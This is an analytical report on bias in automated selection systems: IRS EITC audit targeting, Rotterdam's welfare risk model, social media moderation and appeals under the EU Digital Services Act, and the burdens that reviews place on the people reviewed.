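The IRS designed its main selection program for EITC claims to find people who claim credits they aren't entitled to. A model with that target produced a gap in audit rates between groups close to the real one. When the target was all underreported tax, including tax on hidden income, the gap reversed.

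Targeting overclaimed credits finds different mistakes than targeting unpaid tax. Credit overclaims often involve a child who doesn't qualify, and random audits found such errors on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of other claimants'. The largest amounts of unpaid tax came mostly from people who hid so much business income that they appeared poor enough for the credit, and these people were disproportionately not Black.

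An agency can also choose whether to look for the largest errors in dollars or for the returns most likely to contain any error above a small amount, which the researchers set at $100. This choice had a less consistent effect. Looking for any error reduced the racial gap for credit overclaims, but for total tax it led to more audits of Black claimants. The type of error therefore explains the IRS's results better than the choice between likelihood and size.

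The target explains only part of the gap. A perfect ranking of credit overclaims would have produced a difference of 1.1 percentage points, compared with about 2.0 in practice. Missing data may account for some of the rest. The IRS uses birth records to check whether a claimant is related to a child, so a genuine father can look suspicious if his name isn't on the record. The father's details were missing for 53.6% of children claimed by Black taxpayers and 36.9% of those claimed by others.

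Results from ordinary audits can also be misleading. When a taxpayer doesn't reply to an audit letter, the IRS generally disallows the claim. Elzayn and colleagues point out that a taxpayer who doesn't reply may still have been eligible, and that nonresponse is more common among Black taxpayers. A model trained on these results could count some eligible claimants as overclaimers.

Changing the target would be expensive. An audit of an EITC return with substantial business income costs about $370 in staff time, compared with $23 for other EITC returns. Under the new target, these returns would make up 93% of EITC audits, up from 3%. The researchers calculated that the extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost, but the IRS might have to do fewer audits until it had more trained staff.

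### What the IRS has changed since 2023

In September 2023, the IRS (2023) told the Senate Finance Committee's chairman that its own work had confirmed the study's general findings. It promised far fewer audits by mail of the EITC and similar credits. It had also changed how its risk score used information about where children live. It planned to test two other ways of choosing cases and publish the results.

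The agency also argued that dishonest tax preparers contributed to the gap by filing false claims for their clients. According to the Treasury Advisory Committee on Racial Equity's *Report from the Audit Disparities and Fairness in Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024), the IRS estimated that Black taxpayers made up 26% of EITC claimants who used high-risk preparers and 20% of all claimants. The subcommittee could not verify that this explained the gap, and the difference seems too small to account for most of it. Elzayn and colleagues found that the gap remained after they adjusted for how people prepared their returns, though their adjustment didn't separate high-risk preparers from others.

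The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, reviewed the agency's progress in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). It reports that the IRS had introduced a new scoring model, filled in many missing records of parents and cut the number of EITC audits. The IRS had also started one of the two pilots, using machine learning to look for false business expenses on returns that claimed credits.

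The IRS had no results yet on race, and it had not decided what reduction in the gap would count as success. It agreed to monitor every year the demographics of the people it selected for audit. Cutting the number of audits spares many claimants but doesn't by itself change the ratio between groups' audit rates. If the IRS halved its EITC audits and selected people in the same way, Black claimants would still be audited at about three times the rate of others.

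Later figures don't show whether the ratio has changed, because they don't cover how the IRS chooses among people who claim the same credit. *Things Really Are Getting Worse at IRS* (Williamson and Chen, 2026) reports that the agency lost a quarter of its workforce in 2025. *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* (Hood, 2026) reports that audits still focus on the richest and poorest taxpayers.

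Pressure to pursue credit claims may also grow. Cohn (2026), in *IRS improper payments on tax credits increased last year*, reports that the share of refundable tax credits the IRS paid improperly rose from 21.9% in 2024 to 26.5% in 2025. The advisory subcommittee found that earlier attention to such figures led Congress and government auditors to push for more EITC audits.

### Rotterdam's welfare model

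The Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients from 2017 to 2021. The city investigated an average of about 1,000 of the highest scorers each year. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes how journalists obtained the code and eventually the model. The city refused to release the training data but accidentally included the data in the code behind a set of charts.

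The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills, neighbourhood and the length of a person's last relationship. Some came from caseworkers' comments about things like appearance and attitude. The model passed these inputs through 500 decision trees to produce a score between 0 and 1. Each tree contained up to nine questions and was built to correct the errors of the trees before it.

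The journalists tested the model by copying the data and changing one or more characteristics for everyone. For example, they scored the same people once as men and once as women, then counted how many exceeded the cut-off for the riskiest 10%.

| Comparison | How many times as likely to be flagged |
|---|---:|
| Women and men | 1.25 |
| People with poor Dutch and people with strong Dutch | 2.2 |
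| Mothers in financial difficulty and men with the opposite characteristics | Almost 3 |
| Migrant mothers and single Dutch men | More than 5 |

Parents were also overrepresented among the high scorers by a factor of almost 1.7. Changing only a person's parental status had a much smaller effect, so most of this difference came from other characteristics that parents tend to share.

The training data came from 12,707 earlier investigations, according to PS News (2023), so it covered only people Rotterdam had already investigated. The city had chosen some of them at random, but had investigated others because of anonymous tips or because they belonged to a particular group, such as young men in one neighbourhood. Lighthouse Reports explains how this mixture could mislead a model. If tips uncover more fraud than group investigations, and more women than men enter the data through tips, the model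 may learn to associate being a woman with fraud.

About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, whether deliberately or by mistake, compared with about 21% in the city's random sample. This difference shows that the training data did not represent welfare recipients as a whole, but it doesn't show which groups were harmed. Young people were especially scarce, with only 52 people under 27 where a representative set would have had about 880. Age was still the model's most important input, and younger people received higher scores.

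Rotterdam retrained the model every year on data that included the results of investigations the model had prompted. This could have produced the feedback loop described earlier, although the random cases would have weakened it.

The journalists' experiment shows which characteristics raised a person's score, but not whether those higher scores were wrong. The city withheld the outcome of each investigation, so the journalists couldn't compare scores with actual violations in each group. The city's evaluation found the model only 50% better than random selection. If that figure refers to the hit rate, about 32% of the people the model flagged had broken a rule.

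Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021. The city told the journalists that its own tests had also found bias, and that changing the inputs four times had not removed it. It also acknowledged that language skills were an unacceptable stand-in for a migrant background.

### What random audits measure

Random audits avoid the selective-labels problem because past suspicion plays no part in the choice of cases. DWP's control sample for Universal Credit advances works on a similar principle. Once an agency has estimated a group's base rate *b* from random audits, it can combine it with the group's escalation rate *e* and hit rate *h*:

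catch rate = *eh* ÷ *b*

wrongful escalation rate = *e*(1 − *h*) ÷ (1 − *b*).

These calculations still depend on accurate audits. Elzayn and colleagues note that even the IRS's random audits, which check a return almost line by line, miss some unpaid tax, though mainly among the richest taxpayers.

The cost depends on how precise the estimate needs to be. To estimate a fraud rate of 5% to within one percentage point, an agency needs about 1,800 random cases from each group. At the IRS's staff costs for ordinary EITC audits, that many audits would cost about $42,000 for simple returns and $665,000 for those with substantial business income. Random audits would cost more because they are more thorough.

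An agency that checks people at random also finds less fraud than it would with targeted checks. If 30% of targeted checks find fraud, 1,800 of them would find 540 cases, while 1,800 random checks would find about 90. The other 1,710 people in the random sample would be audited despite having done nothing wrong. The IRS limits both problems by keeping its random audit program small, at about 2% of its audits of 2014 returns.

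A high hit rate in a flagged group doesn't show that an agency was right to single the group out, though an agency without random audits may cite one to defend its choices. Suppose random audits show that 10% of people in each of two groups commit fraud. The agency refers 10% of group A and 2% of group B, and half of the referrals in each group turn out to be fraud. It has then caught half of the people committing fraud in group A but only a tenth of those in group B.

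| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Base rate | 10% | 10% |
| Hit rate | 50% | 50% |
| Escalation rate | 10% | 2% |
| Catch rate | 50% | 10% |
| Wrongful escalation rate | 5.6% | 1.1% |

Honest members of group A are five times as likely to be investigated as honest members of group B, and 90% of the fraud in group B goes unnoticed, but neither problem is visible in the hit rates.

In the tax study, for example, 89.1% of the returns chosen by the model that looked for credit overclaims had some underreporting, as did 90.2% of those chosen by the model that looked for all unpaid tax. The first model would have selected Black claimants for audit about 2.6 times as often as others, while the second would have selected other claimants about 3.8 times as often as Black claimants. The IRS could have defended either model by citing its hit rate of about 90%.

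## Content moderation and unequal access to appeal

A tax audit or benefit check starts when an agency picks a case, but on social media, software often removes a post immediately, and a person reviews it only if the user appeals. One group can therefore fare worse than another in four ways. Platforms may flag its posts more often, its members may appeal less, fewer of their appeals may reach someone who can understand the post, and reviewers may reject more of the appeals they see.

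### From flag to appeal

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) describes how Facebook checks posts. Matching software compares new posts with material Meta has already found to break its rules, and typically removes copies and near-copies. Other software uses artificial intelligence to assess new material, and may leave a post alone, show it to fewer people, remove it or select it for human review. It gives priority for review to posts that could do serious harm, are spreading quickly or are likely to break a rule, so a borderline post from someone with few followers may wait behind a viral one.

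In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million pieces of content in the European Union, not counting advertisements and Marketplace listings. Software made about 81% of these removals, but that share varied widely from rule to rule.

| Rule | Removals | Share automated |
|---|---:|---:|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
| Restricted goods and services | 1.6 million | 71% |
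| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% |

If Facebook removes a photograph for nudity, probably no person has reviewed that post. Someone may have judged an earlier copy, in which case the software repeats that decision, even if it was wrong.

To appeal a removal, a user first needs to learn about it. *User Appeals*, a guide from the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA), explains that platforms often send a notice with a link to an appeal form. Appealing may take only one click or require a written explanation. The appeal reviewer may see the user's explanation and history, or little more than the first reviewer saw.

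*Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati, 2026), a Danish government study of eight platforms, reports that Pinterest and TikTok most often limit who sees a post instead of deleting it. This is harder to notice than a removal, so a user who isn't notified may think that nobody liked the post and never appeal.

### Whose posts platforms remove

Haimson, Delmonaco and colleagues (2021), in *Disproportionate Removals and Differing Content Moderation Experiences for Conservative, Transgender, and Black Social Media Users*, surveyed 909 American adults in autumn 2020. They asked respondents whether a social media site had taken down their content or account in the past year for reasons they disagreed with. They recruited extra transgender people, members of ethnic minorities and conservatives, so the overall figures do not describe the American public.

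Content removals affected 46% of transgender participants and 26% of cisgender ones (people who are not transgender), as well as 34% of conservatives and 25% of political moderates. Account removals affected 19% of transgender and 10% of cisgender participants, 21% of conservatives and 10% of political moderates, and 16% of Black and 10% of white participants.

The researchers then adjusted for age, income, education and other characteristics. The table gives each group's odds of a removal relative to the comparison group, with 95% confidence intervals. Odds are the share of people who had a removal divided by the share who did not.

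| Group | Comparison group | Odds ratio, content | Odds ratio, accounts |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Transgender | Not transgender | 3.2 (2.1–5.1) | 4.0 (2.1–7.6) |
| Conservative | Moderate | 1.8 (1.0–3.0) | 2.9 (1.5–5.9) |
| Black | White | 1.4 (1.0–2.1) | 2.5 (1.5–4.2) |

The difference in content removals between Black and white participants was not statistically significant, but the difference in account removals was.

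These figures do not show how often platforms made mistakes. To look into that, Haimson and colleagues analysed a second survey, in which 207 transgender, Black or conservative people described what they had lost. Some belonged to more than one group.

| What the platform removed | Conservative (70 people) | Transgender (66) | Black (100) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clearly false information | 20.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
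| Posts about Covid-19 | 18.6% | 6.1% | 2.0% |
| Adult content that broke the rules | 14.3% | 4.5% | 11.0% |
| Posts removed as adult although they followed the rules | 2.9% | 21.2% | 8.0% |
| Criticism or insults aimed at a dominant group | 1.4% | 15.2% | 7.0% |
| Posts about racism or racial justice | 1.4% | 6.1% | 11.0% |

Facebook removed one transgender participant's link to an educational blog about surgery, although its rules allowed nudity in that context. A platform removed another transgender participant's cat videos, which it had classed as sexual. A Black participant said Facebook had removed a post about George Floyd's murder as hate speech. Conservative participants more often described posts that did break a rule. One, for example, had written that he hated LGBT people.

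Haimson and colleagues conclude that many of the conservatives' removals were correct, while those of transgender and Black participants were more often mistakes or fell into a "gray area". The evidence of error is strongest for posts removed as adult content and weaker for insults aimed at dominant groups. A platform that bans attacks based on sex may be applying its rule correctly when it removes "Men are trash", even if the user has good reason to object to the rule. An appeal can correct a mistake in applying a rule, but it usually doesn't change the rule.

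The study relies on what people remembered and chose to report. The researchers could not see the removed posts, so they compared participants' descriptions with the platforms' rules. They acknowledge that they are all politically liberal and that none of them is Black, which could have affected how they classified doubtful cases. Some participants did not know whether the platform or a volunteer moderator had removed their post, and the survey could not separate automated decisions from human ones.

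The survey also counted people rather than posts, and someone who posts ten times a day has more chances to have a post removed than someone who posts once a month. To calculate a wrongful removal rate, researchers would need to know how many rule-abiding posts each group made and how many of those the platform removed. The question also left out people who accepted a removal, even if the platform had made a mistake.

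Current rates may differ from those of 2020. Meta announced changes in January 2025 to allow more speech, and the Danish study cites research showing that Meta's moderation of Instagram content in the EU fell by 74% that year. As with IRS audits, a lower total does not necessarily change the ratio between groups.

### Dialect and language

Software can also flag a group's posts because it misreads how members of the group write. Haimson and colleagues describe earlier work that found moderation tools associated words common in African American English, such as "imma" ("I'm going to"), with hate speech and threats. Other tools rated words like "queer" as toxic even when LGBTQ people used them about themselves. If the people who label training posts don't know a dialect, a classifier can learn their mistakes and repeat them on millions of new posts.

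Haimson and colleagues also recount a case from 2019, when Facebook's own researchers tested proposed rules for automatically disabling Instagram accounts. The rules would have disabled Black users' accounts 50% more often than white users'. Managers stopped the research, and the company later introduced similar rules without testing them for racial bias.

These examples predate the language models that companies can now use as moderators. A newer model may handle "imma" correctly and still misjudge sarcasm or a reclaimed slur. A platform could check this by testing the model on rule-abiding posts in several dialects and comparing how many it flags in each.

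The gap between languages is better documented. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) cites research showing that automated moderation works worse outside English, largely because developers concentrate on a few languages with plenty of training data. *Think Outside the Data* (2025) draws on interviews with 22 AI experts who work on languages including Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua. It notes that moderation error rates are typically high in these languages, although some have millions of speakers.

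Human reviewers could make up for weak software, but platforms employ few of them for some languages. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish their moderators' language skills, and the Danish study compared their reports for the second half of 2025. Facebook and Instagram together reported 2,961 moderators for Spanish and 1,923 for Portuguese, but three for Estonian, two for Latvian and one for Maltese. None of the eight platforms covered all 24 official EU languages.

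LinkedIn, X and Pinterest had no Danish-speaking moderators. TikTok had cut its number from 27 to 11 since 2023. Snapchat had the most per million Danish users, with 21, compared with seven at TikTok, six at Facebook and Instagram, and three at YouTube.

Facebook has only one Maltese-speaking moderator, so it cannot have a second one review that moderator's decisions on appeal. It could use translation software or find a Maltese speaker elsewhere in the company, but a translation may lose the slang or irony that the case depends on.

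A language can have many moderators but still have few for the amount of content posted in it. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compared the number of moderators with the volume of posts in each language. Relative to post volume, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic together averaged 55% of English's allocation on YouTube and 7.5% on X. Citing the same research, the trade publication The Media Leader reports that X had about as many moderators for Italian as for Bulgarian, although users wrote 78 times as many posts in Italian.

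These comparisons can understate how many moderators are available for world languages when they count only EU staff. DFRLab's *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures* (2023) notes that Meta and TikTok also had moderators outside the EU who knew languages such as English, Spanish and Portuguese. Estonian and Maltese speakers are less likely to benefit from such staff.

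Platforms with too few moderators can also miss harmful posts. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) estimated what share of hateful tweets Twitter (now X) could have sent for human review with the staff it reported in late 2023. The estimates ranged from about 1% in Spanish to 25% in German. A minority that writes in a neglected language may have harmless posts removed by crude software and also see more abuse that nobody reviews. The staffing figures alone do not show how often either happens.

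Fact-checking by users may not fill the gap. On X, Community Notes lets users add context to a post, but a note appears only if people with different political views rate it helpful. *Two Fault Lines* points out that a small language may have too few raters for this to work.

The official figures leave out some languages. Haj Taleb, in *Making the Digital Service Act Work in Arabic*, argues that the Act's expectations about language follow the official languages of EU countries and so miss Arabic, although many people in the EU use it. Some platforms have Arabic-speaking moderators, but users get less information about them under the rules.

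Social Media Today (2026) reports that Meta's EU moderation staff fell from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in Meta's next report, and that the company had outlined plans to replace moderators with AI. If a language has only one or two moderators, losing one could matter more than losing hundreds who work in Spanish.

### Who appeals and who reaches a person

Appealing takes time and some belief that it will help. The Trust & Safety Professional Association explains that a longer form discourages weak appeals but also deters people who find it hard to explain their case or expect nobody to listen. If the form asks for an explanation, users who write fluently in the platform's main language have an advantage.

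How a platform has treated people in the past can affect whether they appeal. For *Content Moderation Folk Theories And Perceptions of Platform Spirit Among Marginalized Social Media Users*, Mayworm, DeVito and colleagues interviewed 24 people from racial, ethnic, gender or sexual minorities who had lost content or accounts. Many had come to believe that the platform was biased against people like them. Some changed their wording to avoid the software, and others used the platform less or left. Appeal statistics don't count people who do any of these things instead of appealing, even if the removal was a mistake.

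*'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok content moderation* (Are, 2024) examines what happens when people appeal, drawing on interviews with users whose accounts Instagram or TikTok had removed, including activists, sex workers and sex educators. Transgender users and sex workers described particularly serious barriers to recovering their accounts. Users experienced the process as automated and opaque, and its gaps left room for discrimination, fraud and scams. If similar software handles the appeal, it may repeat the original error.

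The study drew on 12 interviews with creators in the UK, Ireland, Italy, Australia and the United States, all of whom had experienced censorship. The creators can explain how an appeal fails, but such a small and selected group can't show how often appeals fail or whether other users succeed more often. Comparing groups would require the platforms' records of similar removals from each group.

Recovering an account can also depend on an identity check. A transgender participant in the survey by Haimson and colleagues tried to open a Facebook account under a chosen name. Facebook deleted the account because the participant had no identity document with that name. Even a careful reviewer may have to refuse to restore such an account unless the platform accepts other evidence.

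Meta's Oversight Board, an outside panel, gives a small number of the company's decisions a much more thorough review and recommends changes to its rules. Hindi (2024), in *Study: Transgender and nonbinary social media users experience disproportionate content removals on social media*, describes a case about two transgender users whose shirtless photographs Instagram had removed. The Board asked for public comments in 2022, which let transgender people criticise the nudity policy itself, something an ordinary appeal form is not designed for.

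The Oversight Board can't examine millions of cases, so its main influence is on policy. Meta's *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* states that the company had responded to 326 of the Board's recommendations by the end of 2025, and that the Board would, for the first time, review Meta's approach to disabling accounts. A change in that approach could help users who never appeal.

### Articles 20 and 21 of the Digital Services Act

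In the EU, Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except those run by small companies, to accept complaints about their moderation decisions free of charge for at least six months after each decision. Users can complain if a platform removes or restricts their posts or suspends their accounts. People who report a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up.

Article 20 also bans platforms from deciding complaints solely by automated means. Legal scholars think platforms might satisfy this ban through general staff oversight, and the article doesn't require staff to know the language of the post. The Danish study reports that social media platforms receive up to 2.5 million complaints a month, so they have a strong incentive to rely on software.

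Article 21 lets users take a dispute to a certified body outside the platform. The platform must engage with the body in good faith but does not have to follow its decision. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026, contains the largest published set of results in this area. The Dublin-based centre handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Pinterest and Threads, and is free for users.

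It received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible, and made 10,285 decisions. Its staff could examine the disputed content in only 2,907 of those cases.

| Type of dispute | Decisions after examining content | Platform overruled |
|---|---:|---:|
| Content removed | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Account suspended | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Content left up | More than 2,100 | 63% |
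| All disputes | 2,907 | 59% |

The other 7,378 decisions, or 72%, were defaults, in which Appeals Centre Europe ruled for the user because the platform had not provided the content. It did not judge whether the original decision was right. Counting defaults as reversals would therefore raise the overall reversal rate from 59% to 88% without showing that platforms had made more mistakes.

People who had lost accounts were the least likely to get a real review. Meta provided content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. In the other disputes, users could win by default and still not get their accounts back. Courthouse News' *Big Tech's moderation mistakes are piling up in Europe's appeals system* reports that platforms often say "operational limitations" prevent them from providing the evidence.

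Language can also be a barrier. Appeals Centre Europe can examine content in most EU languages, but users must fill in its forms in Dutch, English, French, German, Italian, Polish or Spanish. A Hungarian or Romanian speaker needs to know one of these languages or find help.

Despite this barrier, Lithuania, Cyprus, Malta and Slovakia were among the five countries with the most eligible disputes per person. In countries this small, one active organisation can greatly increase the rate. The Slovak association digiQ, for example, submitted disputes about hate speech against Roma people, LGBTQ people, migrants and religious minorities. Most of the posts were in Slovak, and the platforms had either failed to detect them automatically or never assessed them.

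Appeals Centre Europe overruled the platform in 84% of digiQ's cases where it could examine the content. digiQ had picked posts it considered harmful, so the figure doesn't estimate the error rate for all Slovak posts. It does show that experts on a language and its local prejudices can find mistakes that a platform overlooked. Finding the mistakes may not get them corrected, however. Of more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from digiQ and two similar groups, Appeals Centre Europe knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out.

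### What a reversal rate leaves out

Platforms' internal systems reverse far more decisions than outside bodies do. The 30% reversal rate reported by the European Commission amounts to almost 50 million decisions. Outside bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, and overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed.

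It would be wrong to conclude from the first figure that platforms make mistakes in 30% of all their decisions, because people who appeal differ from those who don't. Users are more likely to appeal if they think they followed the rules and care about the post or account. Suppose *m* is the share of removals that are mistakes, *u* is the share of mistaken removals that users appeal, and *v* is the share of correct removals that users appeal. If reviewers are always right,

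reversal rate = *mu* ÷ (*mu* + (1 − *m*)*v*).

The reversal rate equals the error rate only if users appeal mistaken and correct removals at the same rate. If users were ten times as likely to appeal a mistaken removal as a correct one, a 30% reversal rate would mean that only about 4% of removals were mistakes. If they were half as likely to appeal a mistaken removal as a correct one, the same reversal rate would mean that about 46% of removals were mistakes.

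The design of the appeal form can also change the reversal rate. A platform that replaces a one-click appeal with a long questionnaire may get fewer hopeless appeals. Its reversal rate would then rise, even though its software made as many mistakes as before.

Comparing groups by their reversal rates can point in the wrong direction. In this invented example, reviewers decide every appeal correctly.

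| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Posts removed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Removed by mistake | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Mistaken removals appealed | 400 | 200 |
| Correct removals appealed | 450 | 400 |
| **Reversal rate** | 47% | 33% |
| Mistaken removals never corrected | 600 | 1,800 |

The platform makes twice as many mistakes about group B, but the removals from group B look more accurate because fewer of the group's appeals lead to a reversal, as a percentage. Group B's reversal rate is lower because its users appeal only 10% of mistaken removals, while users in group A appeal 40%. If software also rejected half of group B's valid appeals before a person saw them, the group's reversal rate would fall to 17%, which could look like a further improvement.

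Unequal appeals can also affect the next version of the software. According to the Danish study, moderators' decisions often help train moderation algorithms. If the platform in the example used successful appeals to correct its training data, it would correct 40% of its mistakes about group A and 10% of those about group B. This is another form of the selective-labels problem, because the training data lacks corrections for people who never appealed.

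As with benefit claims and tax returns, checking a random sample of removals would give a better estimate of the error rate. To compare error rates across languages, a platform would need a large enough sample in each language and reviewers who could read it. Outsiders can't yet make this comparison with the EU's public database of moderation decisions. *Trading nuance for scale* analysed 439 million entries from eight large platforms and found that software had enforced the vast majority of the decisions, but the database did not record the language of the posts.

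## What a review costs the person reviewed

Random samples can show how often a system escalates people wrongly, but not how much each wrongful escalation harms them. A review can delay a payment or decision, make people work to prove their case, and place an honest person under suspicion. A traveller sent from an ePassport gate to an officer usually loses only a little time. At the other extreme, Dutch parents whom the tax authority wrongly investigated over childcare benefit are still waiting for full compensation.

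### Delay, proof and suspicion

Researchers in public administration call the effort of dealing with the state "administrative burden". Moynihan, Herd and Harvey (2014), in *Administrative Burden*, divide it into learning, compliance and psychological costs. Herd and Moynihan's later book of the same name describes learning costs as those of finding information about a service, and compliance costs as those of meeting its requirements. Psychological costs include stress, stigma and a loss of autonomy.

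Someone who gets a letter about a review faces a learning cost in working out what it means and which documents will count, and a compliance cost in finding and sending them. Both come from having to prove a case, while being treated as a suspect is mainly a psychological cost. Delay has no category of its own, and an agency that simplifies its forms could still keep people waiting for months.

Psychological harm is hard to measure, and much of the evidence comes from individual accounts. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman* (2026) describes a 64-year-old in Bristol whose Universal Credit claim DWP reviewed repeatedly. One review lasted from August 2024 to July 2025 and ended with a demand for almost £2,000. The Independent Case Examiner, which handles complaints about DWP, found that the department had given her wrong advice about her service charges.

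DWP began another review less than three months later, although its rules require a gap of at least six months. It apologised, restarted that review in March 2026 and opened another in November. By then, her doctor had warned the department that she was at risk of suicide. The examiner also found that DWP had ignored her requests to speak to its welfare team. The department apologised again and told her it would not review her claim any more. One case can't show how common such distress is, but this one shows how repeated reviews can add to the harm, which a count of wrong decisions would leave out.

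### How a queue multiplies delay

The length of a delay depends heavily on how close reviewers are to their limit. In a simple model of a queue, cases arrive at random, review times vary around an average, and reviewers take cases in order. Then

mean time in the system = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals),

where capacity is the number of cases reviewers can finish in an hour and arrivals is the number the system escalates in an hour. The time includes both the wait and the review. The table assumes a capacity of 10 cases an hour. Its last two columns spread the time over all genuine users, using the wrongful escalation rates of 5% and 15% from the first identity-check example.

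| Arrivals per hour | Mean time per case | Average loss, group A (5% escalated) | Average loss, group B (15% escalated) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 12 minutes | 0.6 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| 8 | 30 minutes | 1.5 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| 9 | 1 hour | 3 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 9.5 | 2 hours | 6 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 9.9 | 10 hours | 30 minutes | 90 minutes |

A review takes six minutes on average, so almost all of a two-hour delay is waiting. When reviewers are this busy, a small change in the threshold can greatly change the delay. Increasing arrivals from 9.5 to 9.9 an hour, or about 4%, makes the delay five times as long. If arrivals reach 10 an hour, the queue keeps growing and the formula no longer applies. ID.me's video-call waits swung sharply, as one would expect from a service working near its limit.

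If both groups share a queue, group B's unnecessary reviews also delay people from group A. Suppose the system escalates 9.5 cases an hour and a better camera would spare one genuine user from group B a review every hour. The mean time would fall from two hours to 40 minutes for everyone still in the queue.

If a review causes a two-hour delay, one in 20 genuine users in group A loses about two hours, compared with three in 20 in group B. The rest lose no time. Averaged over all genuine users, the loss is 6 minutes in group A and 18 in group B. These averages help an operator compare groups or decide how many reviewers to hire, but they make the harm look milder than it is, because a two-hour delay can make someone miss a shift at work, while almost anyone can spare six minutes.

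The burden is uneven even among people under review. In this model, when the mean time in the system is two hours, the median is about 83 minutes, and one person in 20 spends more than six hours there.

### What happens after a tax credit audit

Some of the best evidence on the after-effects of review comes from US audits of the EITC, the tax credit for low- and middle-income workers. The IRS does most of these audits by post. *The Effects of EITC Correspondence Audits on Low-Income Earners* (Guyton, Leibel and colleagues, 2023) describes what the taxpayer has to do.

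The first letter usually arrives four to eight weeks after a taxpayer files a return. It asks for documents, such as a birth certificate to show how a child is related to the taxpayer or school records to show where the child lives. The taxpayer has 30 days to reply, and the IRS holds the refund until the audit ends. A taxpayer who never replies gets several more notices over about six months and then loses the whole credit. No single auditor handles the case, so a taxpayer who calls twice may have to explain it to two people.

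The people in the study had large refunds at stake. Wage earners reported an average income of about $17,100 and were due an average refund of about $5,700, or four months' income. For self-employed people, the refund was nearly as large relative to income.

Guyton and colleagues measured the effects by using an element of chance in how the IRS chooses audits. The agency gives a risk score to the roughly 22% of EITC returns that fail one of its checks, then uses the score to help choose which ones to audit. Because the volume of returns varies during the filing season, it audits some returns and not others with similar scores. The researchers compared about 510,000 audited returns with 981,000 similar ones that the IRS had scored but not audited, all from 2008 to 2015.

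Few of the audits ended with the taxpayer showing that the claim was right.

| Result of the audit | Self-employed | Wage earners |
|---|---:|---:|
| Letter never delivered, credit refused | 10.6% | 10.8% |
| No reply, credit refused | 43.2% | 41.7% |
| Credit refused, taxpayer agreed | 14.2% | 16.1% |
| Credit refused, taxpayer did not sign an agreement | 24.0% | 22.0% |
| Credit allowed in full or in part | 8.1% | 9.5% |

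More than half of the audits ended in refusal without any reply from the taxpayer. The IRS places the burden of proof on the taxpayer, so its records can't show how many of these people were eligible.

Audited people were also much less likely to claim the credit later. The next table shows the difference between audited and similar unaudited taxpayers, after adjusting for differences that existed before the audit.

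| Change after the audit | Self-employed, 1 year | Self-employed, 4 years | Wage earners, 1 year | Wage earners, 4 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claimed the EITC (percentage points) | −30.5 | −9.5 | −29.3 | −13.3 |
| Filed a tax return (percentage points) | −22.2 | −7.2 | −14.7 | −9.6 |
| Average tax refund | −$1,682 | −$560 | −$1,829 | −$820 |

About 65% of unaudited taxpayers claimed the credit a year later, so an audit cut claims by nearly half. The gap later narrowed, mostly because unaudited taxpayers also stopped claiming, perhaps as their children grew too old, and not because audited taxpayers started again. Over seven years, audited self-employed taxpayers received on average about $5,200 less in refunds, and audited wage earners about $7,000 less. Families may have recovered some of this money, because other taxpayers became more likely to claim the same children.

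The effect on work is less certain. The share of wage earners who reported wages on a tax return fell by about 14 percentage points in the first year, but many had stopped filing. The share with a wage statement from an employer, which doesn't depend on filing, fell by about two points. Guyton and colleagues interpret this as a small, temporary fall in employment, though their margins of error are wide enough that the fall could be due to chance.

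Whether the fall in claims is a harm depends on who stopped claiming. If the audits mostly deterred people who weren't eligible, they worked as intended. People who proved their claims offer a partial test, since an audit gave them no reason to think they were ineligible. In the main sample, their later claims fell by 9 points among the self-employed and 7 among wage earners. But in the researchers' larger set of audits, claims fell by only 2 points among the self-employed and rose by 5 among wage earners. Guyton and colleagues warn that people who win an audit may differ from the rest, so this is weak evidence that audits deter eligible people from claiming.

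The evidence about held refunds is more suggestive. People whose letters never arrived reduced their later claims about as much as those who received a letter and lost the credit. The letter's wording can't have discouraged them, but the missing refund may have. The taxpayers whom the IRS was most likely to audit were the most likely to keep claiming afterwards. If the likelihood of an audit reflects real risk, audits least deter the people whose claims are most suspect.

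Selecting one group for review more often would expose a larger share of its members to these effects. Elzayn and colleagues found that the IRS audited 3.00% of Black EITC claimants and 1.04% of others. If an audit stops 30% of people from claiming the following year, whatever their race, audits would stop about nine in every 1,000 Black claimants and three in every 1,000 others. This is a rough estimate, because Guyton and colleagues left out married couples who file together and the highest-risk returns.

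### Refunds held by identity-theft filters

The IRS also holds refunds when its software suspects that someone has filed a return in another person's name. A genuine taxpayer then has to prove their identity. According to TheTaxBook's *National Taxpayer Advocate Issues Mid-Year Report to Congress*, which summarises a 2025 report by the head of an independent watchdog office within the IRS, the software flagged about 2.1 million returns that season, and the agency typically took several months to resolve these cases.

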